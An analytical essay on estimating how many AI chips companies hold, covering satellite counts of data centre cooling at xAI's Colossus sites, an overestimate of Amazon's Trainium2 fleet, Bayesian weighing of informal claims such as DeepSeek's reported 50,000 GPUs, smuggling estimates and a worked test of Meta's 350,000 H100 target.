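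CoreWeave also owned GPUs that it hadn't yet plugged in. Epoch AI estimates that it owned about 520,000 GPUs in total at the end of 2025, with an interval of 507,000–534,000. Epoch AI mentions 79,000 GPUs in storage, which would bring the total to 576,000, but 79,000 seems to be the number CoreWeave needed for the whole next quarter. Epoch AI assumed that CoreWeave had bought only 40% of those, or about 32,000, by the end of December. Adding them to the GPUs already plugged in gives 529,000.

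### Counting chips from above

Few companies disclose their power capacity as clearly as CoreWeave, but outsiders can estimate it from the buildings. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that the chillers a large site needs are hard to hide. Analysts find a site through news reports or planning documents, buy satellite images and count the cooling units on the roof and around the walls. The size of the units and the number of fans indicate how much heat each can remove:

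IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. Permits provide another estimate. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so owners usually have to declare their number and size. At a Google site in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the flow of cooling water, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

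Epoch AI thinks its estimates of a data center's IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. When it checked them against other evidence, they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but it had already tuned the model to some of the same data. Misidentifying the cooling equipment causes bigger errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

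The final step, converting power to a number of chips, requires knowing the chip model. Where nobody has disclosed it, Epoch AI infers it from its own estimates of what the owner was buying a quarter earlier, so the count isn't completely independent of the sales figures it might be used to test. The count is also hard for others to repeat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based model to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to read the images.

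### xAI's Colossus sites

xAI, now part of SpaceX, keeps nearly all its chips at two sites, so a count of the buildings comes close to a count of the company. In SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*, analysts counted 119 chillers at Colossus 2 on 22 August 2025. They estimated 200 megawatts of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. SpaceX later confirmed that number in its S-1, the filing a company makes before it sells shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GB200 "processors" and 210 megawatts of computing power.

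The exact match was partly luck, since the same cooling would support only 96,000 GPUs at Epoch AI's figure of 2,080 watts each. The filing also shows that SpaceX used "GB200" to mean a single GPU package. It implies 1,909 watts per processor, which is about right for one package and far too little for a superchip with two.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) combines the filing with satellite images to date each stage:

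| Date | GPUs at the site | IT power | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 946 MW | 1.11 million |
| February 2027 (projected) | not given | 1,531 MW | 1.82 million |

The June row is the least certain. SpaceX described the last 220,000 GPUs as its next phase of expansion. Epoch AI used the images to judge whether the site could already run them, and found cooling for about 850 megawatts. If cooling was the limit, the site was running about 10% fewer chips than the table shows.

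Images were especially useful in January 2026, when Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported that Epoch AI had found only 350 megawatts of cooling. That is enough for roughly 155,000–168,000 Blackwells, far fewer than the advertised 550,000. The site came close to a gigawatt about five months later.

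Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, found that Colossus 2 was drawing no power from the local utility and relied on its own generation nearby, so an analyst who looked only at the utility's customers would have counted no chips there.

### Why site counts trail purchases

An estimate based on cooling equipment measures how many chips a site can run, which can change even when the number of chips doesn't. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lowers its estimate for xAI's older site from 276,000 H100e in July 2025 to 209,000 in September, after workers removed some of the chillers. The estimate returns to 276,000 in November, when a new substation was due to start supplying the building. xAI almost certainly still owned the other 67,000 H100e during those two months.

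The number of GPUs at Colossus 1 is better established. Together, earlier reports count 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 B200s, or 230,000 in all. When Anthropic agreed to rent the site in May 2026, it said the site had over 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts of power.

A company can buy far more chips than its buildings can yet run. At the end of 2025, xAI's two sites could run about 550,000 H100e, and by mid-June 2026 they could run 1.39 million. xAI had to order and receive the additional chips before it could switch them on, so it probably owned some of them by December 2025.

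Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt helps test this. Colossus 1 has about 278 megawatts of Hoppers and 62 megawatts of Blackwells, and by June Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of Blackwells:

0.278 × $18 billion + (0.062 + 0.946) × $25 billion ≈ $30 billion

The unnamed company that Nvidia moved into its hyperscale group had spent about $22 billion by the end of 2025. It spent another $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026, so its total by late April was $27–30 billion, depending on how much of January the first figure includes. This total is close to what the buildings imply, which makes Gene Munster's suggestion that the company is SpaceX more likely. It also suggests that the 350,000 H100e missing from Epoch AI's count for 2025 were chips that did not yet have power.

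The gap may soon widen again. Morales (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year*, reported in September that the company would soon have 1.44 million GPUs. The 660,000 new GPUs would need about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power if they are B300s. Epoch AI's August projection for Colossus 2 added only 585 megawatts by February 2027, enough for about 260,000 of them. The company is building a 1.2-gigawatt power plant to bring the systems fully online, but even if all its power went to computing, it could run only 530,000. SpaceXAI may well receive all 660,000 GPUs by the end of December, but it is much less likely to have them all running by then.

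### The Trainium2 error

Amazon is the clearest example of a site-based estimate going wrong. In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later, Amazon disclosed that it had just over 1.4 million, so the estimate was about 1.8 times the actual number. The extra 1.1 million chips would have been equivalent to over 700,000 H100e, more than xAI's whole fleet at the time.

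The estimate started from Project Rainier, the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic. Epoch AI put about 714,000 Trainium2s at the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, and 320,000 at one in Madison County, Mississippi. It then had to allow for chips elsewhere, both those that Anthropic used at other sites and those that served Amazon's other customers and its own products:

total = chips at Rainier ÷ (Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips × Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s)

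Epoch AI later published a range for each share. The result changes a great deal within those ranges:

| Rainier's share of Anthropic's chips | Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% | 90% | 1.35 million |
| 77.5% | 75% | 1.78 million |
| 70% | 60% | 2.46 million |

The lowest shares give the original estimate of 2.5 million chips, and the highest give a total close to Amazon's figure. If the site counts were right, the mistake was assuming that Amazon had a large fleet outside Rainier. The original estimate implied almost 1.5 million chips elsewhere, while Amazon's disclosure allows for fewer than 400,000. Epoch AI had little evidence for how many chips were outside Rainier, and it calls its range for Anthropic's share a "rough guess".

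The site counts may have been too high as well. Standard Amazon data centres have no obvious fans outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. For New Carlisle, Epoch AI had Amazon's statement that nearly 500,000 chips were there by October, and a target of a million by year-end. If the two sites held 814,000 chips instead of 1.03 million, the middle row of the table would give 1.4 million without any change to the shares. We can't tell from Amazon's single total which error mattered more. Timing explains little of the gap, since Epoch AI allows only about 10% for the date of the disclosure and the vague word "landed".

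A supply-side forecast had been much closer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, so the total for both years would be about 1.4 million. The forecast was almost a year old when Epoch AI published, which was a good reason to doubt it, but a disagreement that large should at least have widened Epoch AI's range.

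No one could have caught the mistake by checking Amazon's capex. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium2 costs about $4,000, so 1.1 million of them would cost $4.4 billion, less than 4% of Amazon's annual capex.

Epoch AI's reworked model gives 1.9 million Trainium2s, with a 90% interval of 1.3–2.7 million, or a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. That range is no wider than Epoch AI's usual error for the power of a single site, and its first estimate was off by a factor of 1.8. A factor of two is safer for a company with many unseen sites. The estimate for xAI needs a smaller margin because its two known sites hold nearly all its chips. Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that the data centres it tracks hold 46% of all AI computing power in use worldwide, with an interval of 30–79%. Scaling up from those sites could give global totals that differ by a factor of 2.6.

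## How much is an informal claim worth as evidence?

Most companies publish neither a chip count nor the power capacity of their data centres. Often the only direct evidence is one sentence from an executive, an unnamed insider or a stranger on a forum. To weigh it, ask how much likelier someone would be to make the claim if it were true than if it were false. That ratio multiplies the odds the claim had before anyone made it:

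new odds = old odds × (chance of hearing the claim if true ÷ chance of hearing it if false)

Suppose other evidence gives a 5% chance that a company has 50,000 H100s, which is odds of 1 to 19. An executive then says the company has them. If the executive would say so half the time when it was true and a tenth of the time when it was false, the ratio is 5:

new odds = (1 ÷ 19) × 5 = 5 to 19

5 ÷ (5 + 19) ≈ 21%

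The remark makes the claim about four times as likely, but the claim is still probably false. If the starting probability were 30%, the same remark would raise it to 68%. An analyst can estimate the starting probability from the company's budget, its buildings or the share of output that similar buyers get.

A motive to exaggerate makes a false claim more likely, so it lowers the ratio. If the executive would make the claim 25% of the time when it was false, the ratio drops to 2 and the result is about 10%. Statements that hurt the speaker's case should get a higher ratio, because people rarely invent them.

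### Counting a repeated claim once

If a second person makes the claim independently and the ratio is again 5, the odds become 25 to 19, a probability of 57%. If ten news articles all report the same interview, they would have appeared whether the claim was true or false, so the ratio for each repeat is 1 and the probability stays at 21%. Treating the ten articles as independent would multiply the original odds by 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, and make the claim look practically certain. A later article adds something only if its reporter found new evidence, such as an invoice or another person with direct knowledge.

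### What a false statement costs the speaker

The table ranks six kinds of source by how serious the consequences of making a false statement would be. The ratios are rough judgements for a statement about chips a company already has. The last column applies each ratio to a claim that initially had a 5% probability of being true.

| Source | Cost of a false statement | Ratio | 5% becomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
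| Securities filing | Lawsuits, fines and sometimes prosecution | 500 | 96% |
| Earnings call | Much the same, though speakers improvise | 100 | 84% |
| Named executive on social media | Embarrassment, and sometimes legal trouble | 5 | 21% |
| Anonymous leak in an established outlet | Little for the source, some reputation for the reporter | 5 | 21% |
| Analyst's note | Clients, if the analyst is often wrong | 4 | 17% |
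| Forum post | Almost nothing | 1.2 | 6% |

The threat of a penalty discourages lying more than it prevents honest mistakes. An analyst may sincerely believe a bad estimate, and an executive who knows the true count may describe it carelessly. If an analyst's note includes the arithmetic, readers can check each input, so the note can deserve more weight than it has in the table.

The high ratios for filings and earnings calls don't apply to plans. US securities law gives companies considerable protection for forecasts that come with suitable warnings, so a company risks much less by missing next year's chip target than by misstating how many chips it has now.

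### How a true number becomes a false claim

Many wrong claims start with a number that correctly described something else. The units may change when one writer repeats another's figure, since some writers use "GB200" to mean one GPU and others use it to mean two. A reporter may also treat planned purchases as chips the company already has, or count rented chips as owned.

A claim that a company "has" chips can mislead when the company rents them. Megaspeed is a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of evading export controls. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that it bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. Such rentals are generally legal. A report that Alibaba "has" these chips could lead someone to count them as Alibaba's property,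 or as chips in China.

Motives can bias an informal claim in either direction. A start-up that is raising money benefits from appearing to have many chips, while a company that advertises its efficiency benefits from appearing to have few. People who want stricter export controls have a reason to believe high estimates of Chinese holdings, and a chipmaker that wants to sell to China has a reason to play down smuggling.

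### DeepSeek's 50,000 GPUs

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model drew worldwide attention in January 2025, partly because DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million to train V3, the base model for R1. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC, "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." According to Fortune (2025), Wang added that DeepSeek couldn't talk about them because of US export controls. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with DeepSeek, replied "Obviously" on X.

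Neither man named a source. News sites then repeated the remark with small changes. TweakTown's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs says CEO* and Zafar's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs* put it in their headlines. Asia Business Daily's *China's 'Low-Cost AI' DeepSeek Claims to Have Latest GPU* took it from a post that Musk had shared. The Express Tribune's *DeepSeek AI 'using banned Nvidia H100' chips despite ban* (2025) called it a "revelation". Cyber Daily's *DeepSeek allegedly used banned chips, says Scale AI CEO* (2025) reported Wang as claiming that DeepSeek had "made use of" the chips, which goes further than saying it had them. All of this coverage traces back to one interview, so it counts as one piece of evidence.

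DeepSeek's silence about owning H100s is hardly evidence either way. If it had smuggled them, it would keep quiet because of export controls, as Wang points out, but if it didn't own any, it would also have had nothing to announce.

### What DeepSeek's papers disclose

DeepSeek's own figures are much smaller, but most of them describe training runs rather than everything it had. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) describes a cluster of 10,000 A100s, the generation before Hopper. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for China. The training took 2.788 million GPU hours:

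2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ÷ 24 ≈ 57 days

That cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, excluding earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek repeated the figure of 2,048 H800s in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), four months after Wang's interview.

The papers show that DeepSeek and its parent had at least about 12,000 GPUs between them. The papers are weak evidence against a total of 50,000, because AI companies rarely use all their chips for one training run. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made this point about both DeepSeek and its American rivals (Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). A company with 50,000 GPUs could truthfully report that it trained a model on 2,048.

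### From 50,000 H100s to 50,000 Hoppers

SemiAnalysis published a different version of the claim on 31 January 2025. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper GPUs, which they noted was not the same as 50,000 H100s. The table converts SemiAnalysis's breakdown, as given in heise online's *DeepSeek*, to H100-equivalents.

| Chip | Number | H100e per chip | H100e |
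| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| H20 | 30,000 | 0.15 | 4,500 |
| Total | 50,000 | – | 24,500 |

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) equates almost $18 billion of H20s with about 220,000 H100e. At roughly $12,000 each, $18 billion buys 1.5 million chips, so each H20 counts as about 0.15 H100e. On this measure, DeepSeek's fleet had half the computing power that Wang's remark implied. The gap is smaller for answering users' queries, because the H20 has more and faster memory than the H100.

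The two claims also differ in other ways. Patel and colleagues described many of the H20s as still on order, so some of the 50,000 may not have arrived. DeepSeek also shared the chips with High-Flyer, which used some of them for trading. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* left out these details and reported that the company "has a fleet of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs".

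SemiAnalysis was also less sure of the chip count than the headlines suggested. Patel and colleagues "believe" the figure of 50,000, but they are "confident" only that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs. At 2023 prices for the H100s and H800s and 2024 prices for the H20s, the mix in the table would cost about $980 million, or $19,600 per chip:

$500 million ÷ $19,600 ≈ 25,500 chips

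The claim they were confident about therefore supports only half as many Hoppers, and even fewer if some of the money was spent on the A100s.

One of their other arguments has aged badly. They wrote that the R1 paper left out the computing power used because the number would have shown that DeepSeek had more GPUs than it let on. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) does give the number. DeepSeek used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an early version, and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing data took another 5,000 GPU hours:

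512 × (198 + 80) + 5,000 ≈ 147,000 GPU hours

That's about 5% of what V3 needed. If the disclosure is accurate, DeepSeek could have trained R1 on a quarter of its V3 cluster.

Amodei had also spoken of "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but he corrects this to a mix of Hopper chips in a footnote to the essay. The correction deserves extra weight because he was arguing for export controls at the time, and the original claim would have helped his argument. He credits SemiAnalysis for the mix. Wang may have heard the same figure, and heise online suggests that he misunderstood it.

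This possibility leaves Wang's remark with almost no value as evidence, because if people in the industry were already talking about 50,000 Hoppers, he could easily have said "H100s" whether or not that was the right model. The likelihood ratio for 50,000 H100s is then close to 1. DeepSeek probably didn't have 50,000 H100s. It's believable that it had access to tens of thousands of Hoppers, some of them still on order, but the main source for the figure of 50,000 is SemiAnalysis's own assertion.

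### What has emerged since

In December 2025, unnamed sources claimed that DeepSeek was training on smuggled Blackwells. Nvidia called the reports far-fetched, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia would probably have said so whether or not they were true, so its denial is weak evidence.

Technical evidence followed in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking starting values, and their pattern depends partly on the chip that generates them. Traces of this pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for hardware settings that would reproduce these traces. DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, while both versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had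 disclosed their hardware.

That strongly supports the part of the leak about Blackwells. It doesn't show that anyone smuggled them, because the method doesn't reveal where the chips were and DeepSeek could have rented them abroad. The fingerprint also identifies the chip that started the model, which may not have done all the training. DeepSeek's own account is vague on this point. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes testing part of the company's software on Nvidia GPUs and Huawei Ascend chips, but doesn't specify there which Nvidia model it used.

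The new evidence does little to settle the claim from 2025. It can't distinguish H100s from H800s or H200s, so we can't tell from V3 whether DeepSeek had any of the banned H100s. Unemployment Labs estimates that the larger V4 model needed 2,000–2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750–6,000, but this again covers only the chips used in one training run. The V4 estimate does make it more plausible that DeepSeek could get restricted chips when it wanted them.

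### Why production totals can't settle it

Nvidia's sales figures can't show whether DeepSeek had 10,000 Hoppers or 50,000. Nvidia sold an estimated 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024, not counting H20s. A 15% error in that total would be about 400,000 chips, eight times the 50,000 in dispute. DeepSeek's supposed 30,000 H20s are about 3% of the 960,000 H20s that Nvidia sold that year.

Comparing the claim with the total number of smuggled chips helps a little more. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 159,000 H100e into China in 2024, with a 90% interval of 64,000–419,000. If DeepSeek got 50,000 smuggled H100s that year, that was 12–78% of the total. SemiAnalysis's version requires only 10,000, or 2–16%. The smaller claim is easier to believe, but the range is too wide to rule out the larger one.

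### How many chips have smugglers moved?

For 2024 and 2025 together, Epoch AI's interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with a median of 660,000. It combines two estimates.

One Epoch AI estimate of smuggled chips starts from indictments and press reports, which describe about 157,000 chips with the computing power of 282,000 H100s. Two cases make up 89% of that computing power. In one, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other involves Megaspeed, where Nvidia couldn't find about 50,000 chips during an audit. Epoch AI discounts the allegations, since some may be false, and then scales the total up to allow for undetected smuggling. The true total is 1.25 times what investigators and reporters found if they caught 80% of all smuggling, and ten times if they caught 10%.

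The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38–150 sellers, each selling 204–12,000 chips a year. It took this approach from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable".

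The supply-chain estimate has a median of about 530,000 H100e, and the seller estimate about 700,000. They agree fairly well, but both rely partly on the same cases. An analyst at the publication ChinaTalk arrived at 452,000 by extending CNAS's figure for 2024 into 2025, so the CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates are not three independent confirmations.

Customs records are more independent. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the Supermicro case, $2.5 billion of servers held about 141,000 H100e, or $17,700 per H100e. At that price, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e from Malaysia alone. The real number could be lower, because some of the servers may not have contained banned chips.

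The Megaspeed case is still changing. According to Grunewald, Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the missing chips in other warehouses. The failed audit deserves a higher ratio than this statement because it hurt Nvidia, while the statement helps it. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without this case, the known total falls from 282,000 H100e to 171,000.

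In a newer leak, the news site The Information reported that a Megaspeed executive had helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China, citing two people who know her. Nobody has established how many of those chips are already counted in the known cases, so it would be a mistake to add them all to the current count of 157,000. The total would reach 397,000 only if there were no overlap.

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. This claim doesn't contradict Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled computing power, which is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

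### Two claims from Elon Musk

In April 2024 an account on X ranked companies by how many H100s they had, with Meta's 350,000 among the largest totals. Musk replied that Tesla would be second and xAI third "if measured correctly". Another account turned this into a range for Tesla, and Wccftech reported that the company owned between 30,000 and 350,000 H100s. Nobody had counted Tesla's chips. The upper limit was Meta's total and the lower limit was the top of the same account's 26,000–30,000 estimate for xAI, because Tesla supposedly ranked between the two.

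The top of the range, 350,000 H100s, was doubtful even then. At about $28,200 each, the chips would have cost almost $10 billion, but in January 2024 Musk had said only that Tesla would spend more than $500 million on Nvidia hardware that year and that competing in AI took at least several billion dollars a year.

Tesla later disclosed that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity at the end of September 2025, according to Epoch AI. Tesla didn't explain how it converted its chips to H100e, and the figure excludes any chips it used for other purposes. But its fleet was presumably smaller 17 months earlier, so the true number was probably in the lowest third of the range. The midpoint, 190,000, would have been at least 58% too high.

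Musk's claim that xAI's Colossus site had 100,000 H100s held up much better. Sherwood News mentioned it in early 2025 while covering DeepSeek. Later reports put 150,000 H100s at the site, though they don't prove that all of the first 100,000 were running when Musk said so. A false claim would have been risky, because outsiders knew where the building was and could estimate its power and cooling. Musk also planned to expand Colossus to a million GPUs. In June 2026 xAI's two Memphis sites had room for about 670,000, so counting the plan as a holding would still have given a figure about 50% too high more than a year later.

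### Why leaks are still worth using

Rejecting every anonymous report would make some estimates worse. Google and Amazon don't disclose their Nvidia purchases, so Epoch AI relied partly on leaked Blackwell orders when it judged that both were still large Nvidia customers in 2025. Without a leak, an estimate for such a buyer is often a guess based on capital spending.

Smuggled chips are an even clearer case, because smugglers don't file accounts. Allen, in *Written Testimony*, to a US House committee, describes interviews that The Information held in mid-2024 with people from eight smuggling networks. Each network gave evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. In another deal from Epoch AI's list, a broker sold 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, the eight networks had moved at least:

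8 × $100 million ÷ $50,000 = 16,000 H100s

Prosecutors didn't charge a Supermicro co-founder until March 2026. An analyst who waited for such court documents would have missed these networks for more than a year and a half.

A leak deserves more weight when it includes checkable details, such as a site, chip model, price or delivery date. It deserves even more if reporters have seen documents or a second outlet has its own source. A bare total from one unnamed person can justify a wider range for a company's holdings, but it rarely justifies moving the central estimate all the way to the leaked number.

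## How is one claim tested from start to finish?

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on Instagram that Meta's new infrastructure would include "350,000 H100s by the end of this year". He put Meta's total at "almost 600,000 H100s equivalents of compute if you include other GPUs", according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta will have 350,000 of Nvidia's fastest AI GPUs*. The H100 claim suits a full test because it gives a chip model, a quantity and a date. Epoch AI has no independent confirmation that Meta reached the target, so the test has to rely mainly on estimates.

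### Fixing the meaning

The post describes the stock of chips Meta would have at the end of 2024, which includes chips it bought in 2023. Epoch AI reads it as a plan to buy 340,000 Hoppers during 2024, which makes Omdia's estimate of 224,000 look like a shortfall of a third. That comparison is unfair to Meta because it leaves out the 2023 purchases.

Three other choices affect the answer:

- **Model.** Meta may have taken some H200s in place of H100s, so the main test counts both.
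- **Possession.** Meta's annual report for 2024 describes its leases as mostly data centres, offices, colocation space and network infrastructure. Its chips are therefore probably its own, but some may not have been running by December.
- **Equivalents.** Zuckerberg's "other GPUs" would include AMD's MI300 and Nvidia's older A100. They wouldn't include MTIA, the chip Meta designs for itself, because it isn't a GPU.

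So the claim to test is that Meta owned at least 350,000 H100s and H200s on 31 December 2024, whether or not they were running. A slight shortfall shouldn't count heavily against Meta, since SiliconANGLE (2024) quotes Zuckerberg as saying "around 350,000".

It is important to check the original wording because the claim changed as people repeated it. Reuters' *Meta bringing together AI research and product teams* (2024) turned 600,000 H100-equivalents into "600,000 total GPUs". In March, Meta (2024) wrote that it was "aiming" for a portfolio that included 350,000 H100s, but ITPro's *Meta unveils two new GPU clusters* reported that Meta would "acquire" 350,000. By June, Meta (2024) itself described "a plan to scale to 600,000 GPUs in the next year", which changed both the unit and the deadline. In July, the subheading of Keegan's *Just four companies are hoarding tens of billions of dollars*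 said one company "has 350,000 of them", though the article itself says Meta was aiming for that number.

### What Meta had before 2024

Omdia expected Meta to receive 150,000 H100s by the end of 2023, according to TechSpot's *Server shipments for 2023 are down but revenue is growing*. Palazzolo (2023) reports in *All I Want For Christmas is GPUs* that industry experts thought Omdia's chart of Nvidia's 2023 customers looked "directionally accurate". Their view supports Omdia's ranking of the buyers more than its chip counts.

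There is good reason to think Omdia's count of Meta's chips is too high. Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter of 2023. Guru3D's *Omdia's Estimate of Nvidia's H100 Compute GPU Shipments in Q2* assumes a weight of about six pounds each and converts that to over 300,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates only 151,000 for the same quarter, with an interval of 128,000–179,000. If Omdia overcounted Meta's chips by the same factor of about two, Meta had about 75,000.

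Omdia's later work also suggests that 150,000 is too high for Meta's 2023 purchases. Omdia estimated that Hopper shipments to Nvidia's 12 largest customers more than tripled in 2024, according to *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*. Going from 150,000 to 224,000 would be a rise of only 49% for Meta. If Meta's purchases had also tripled, it would have bought about 75,000 in 2023.

Meta's share of revenue gives a slightly higher number. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 833,000 H100s from April to December 2023, and 11% of that is 92,000. Meta built two clusters of 24,576 H100s each in late 2023, so it had at least 49,152.

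A reasonable starting stock is 100,000, with a 90% interval of about 60,000–165,000. Meta then needed another 250,000 Hoppers in 2024:

250,000 ÷ 2.7 million sold ≈ 9.3% of the year's output

If the target had meant 350,000 new chips, Meta would have needed 13%.

### What Meta bought in 2024

Analysts estimate that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2024. That share of 2.7 million Hoppers is 297,000 chips. Adjusting for large buyers' discounts raises the count to 309,000, and also excluding H20 sales raises it to 355,000.

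Omdia's estimate for Meta, which Fortune (2024) reported that December, is much lower at 224,000. But Omdia's hyperscaler counts seem to be about 18% too low, perhaps because they leave out the end of the year. Adjusting Meta's count for that shortfall gives 273,000.

Capital spending sets a limit. Meta's capex was $39.2 billion in 2024. If two thirds of it went on equipment, and each Hopper cost $40,000 with its share of the server and network (an assumption), Meta could have bought at most:

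$39.2 billion × 2/3 ÷ $40,000 ≈ 650,000 Hoppers

Meta's annual report allows a second version of this check. The original cost of the servers and network assets on Meta's books rose from $46.8 billion to $68.4 billion, an increase that would pay for at most 540,000 Hoppers. That ceiling is a little too low, because Meta removes old servers from the total when it retires them. Meta charged $15.3 billion of depreciation on all its property, but accumulated depreciation rose by only $10.2 billion, so it removed assets on which it had already taken about $5 billion of depreciation. If those were all servers, the ceiling rises to about 670,000.

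| Evidence | Hoppers bought in 2024 | Stock at the end of 2024, with 100,000 from before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needed to meet the target | 250,000 | 350,000 |
| Omdia, as published | 224,000 | 324,000 |
| Omdia, scaled up | 273,000 | 373,000 |
| Share of revenue, unadjusted | 297,000 | 397,000 |
| Share of revenue, adjusted | 309,000–355,000 | 409,000–455,000 |
| Capex ceiling | 540,000–670,000 | 640,000–770,000 |

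Only Omdia's published count falls short of the target, and whether it does depends on the starting stock. With Omdia's own 2023 figure of 150,000 chips as the starting stock, the total is 374,000, which meets the target. Omdia seems to have counted too many chips in 2023 and too few in 2024, so the two errors partly cancel in the total.

The capex ceiling is too high to help much. Meta could have afforded either 250,000 Hoppers, at about a quarter of its capex, or 350,000, at about 36%.

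### What Meta disclosed later

Meta (2025) reported in September that it had emptied five production data centres to build a single cluster of 129,000 H100s. With the two clusters from 2023, that makes about 178,000.

A total of 129,000 GPUs is roughly consistent with the power available in five buildings. Meta had designed each of its earlier clusters of 24,576 H100s to use all the power in one building. At 1,472 watts per GPU, a cluster of that size needs 36 megawatts. Spreading 129,000 GPUs evenly over five buildings puts 25,800 in each, which needs 38 megawatts.

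This is good evidence that Meta had at least half of the 350,000, although Meta doesn't say when it finished the big cluster. It provides little evidence about the other half, since Meta ran dozens of clusters and didn't list them.

A Meta presentation in November 2024 reportedly put the company's holdings at 350,000 H100s and 600,000 H100 equivalents. This statement is more direct than the earlier evidence but weaker, because both numbers match the target and the speaker may have been repeating the plan. It raises the odds that the claim is true only a little.

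In August 2025 a Meta researcher presented a slide that put the company's Nvidia GPUs alone at "over 600K H100 equivalents" (Bland (2025), in *AI Infra at Meta*). The slide links to Meta's post from March 2024, which gave nearly 600,000 as a target and included chips from other makers. Converge Digest's *Hot Interconnects* (2025) then reported that the fleet "now exceeds" 600,000. Bland may have had a new count, but the slide would look the same if the speaker had copied the old target, so it should barely change the odds that Meta met the target on time. Even a new count would describe August 2025, eight months after the deadline.

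Zuckerberg also announced in January 2025 that Meta planned to end that year with more than 1.3 million GPUs, according to Fortune (2025), which is again a planned total rather than a count.

### Combining uncertain factors

Meta's 2024 purchases are the product of two uncertain numbers, Nvidia's output and Meta's share of it. The estimates above run from 224,000 to 355,000. Omdia's published count, at the bottom, is probably too low, and a share of 11.5% falls near the middle of the others:

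2.7 million × 11.5% ≈ 310,000

Suppose the output figure has a typical error of 15% and the share a typical error of 20%. "Typical" here means one standard deviation, so the truth falls within that distance about two thirds of the time. If the errors are independent, the error in the product is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(15² + 20²) = √625 = 25%

Adding the two errors would give 35%, which overstates the uncertainty because an unusually high output figure will often be paired with a share that is about right or too low. Using only the larger error would understate the uncertainty.

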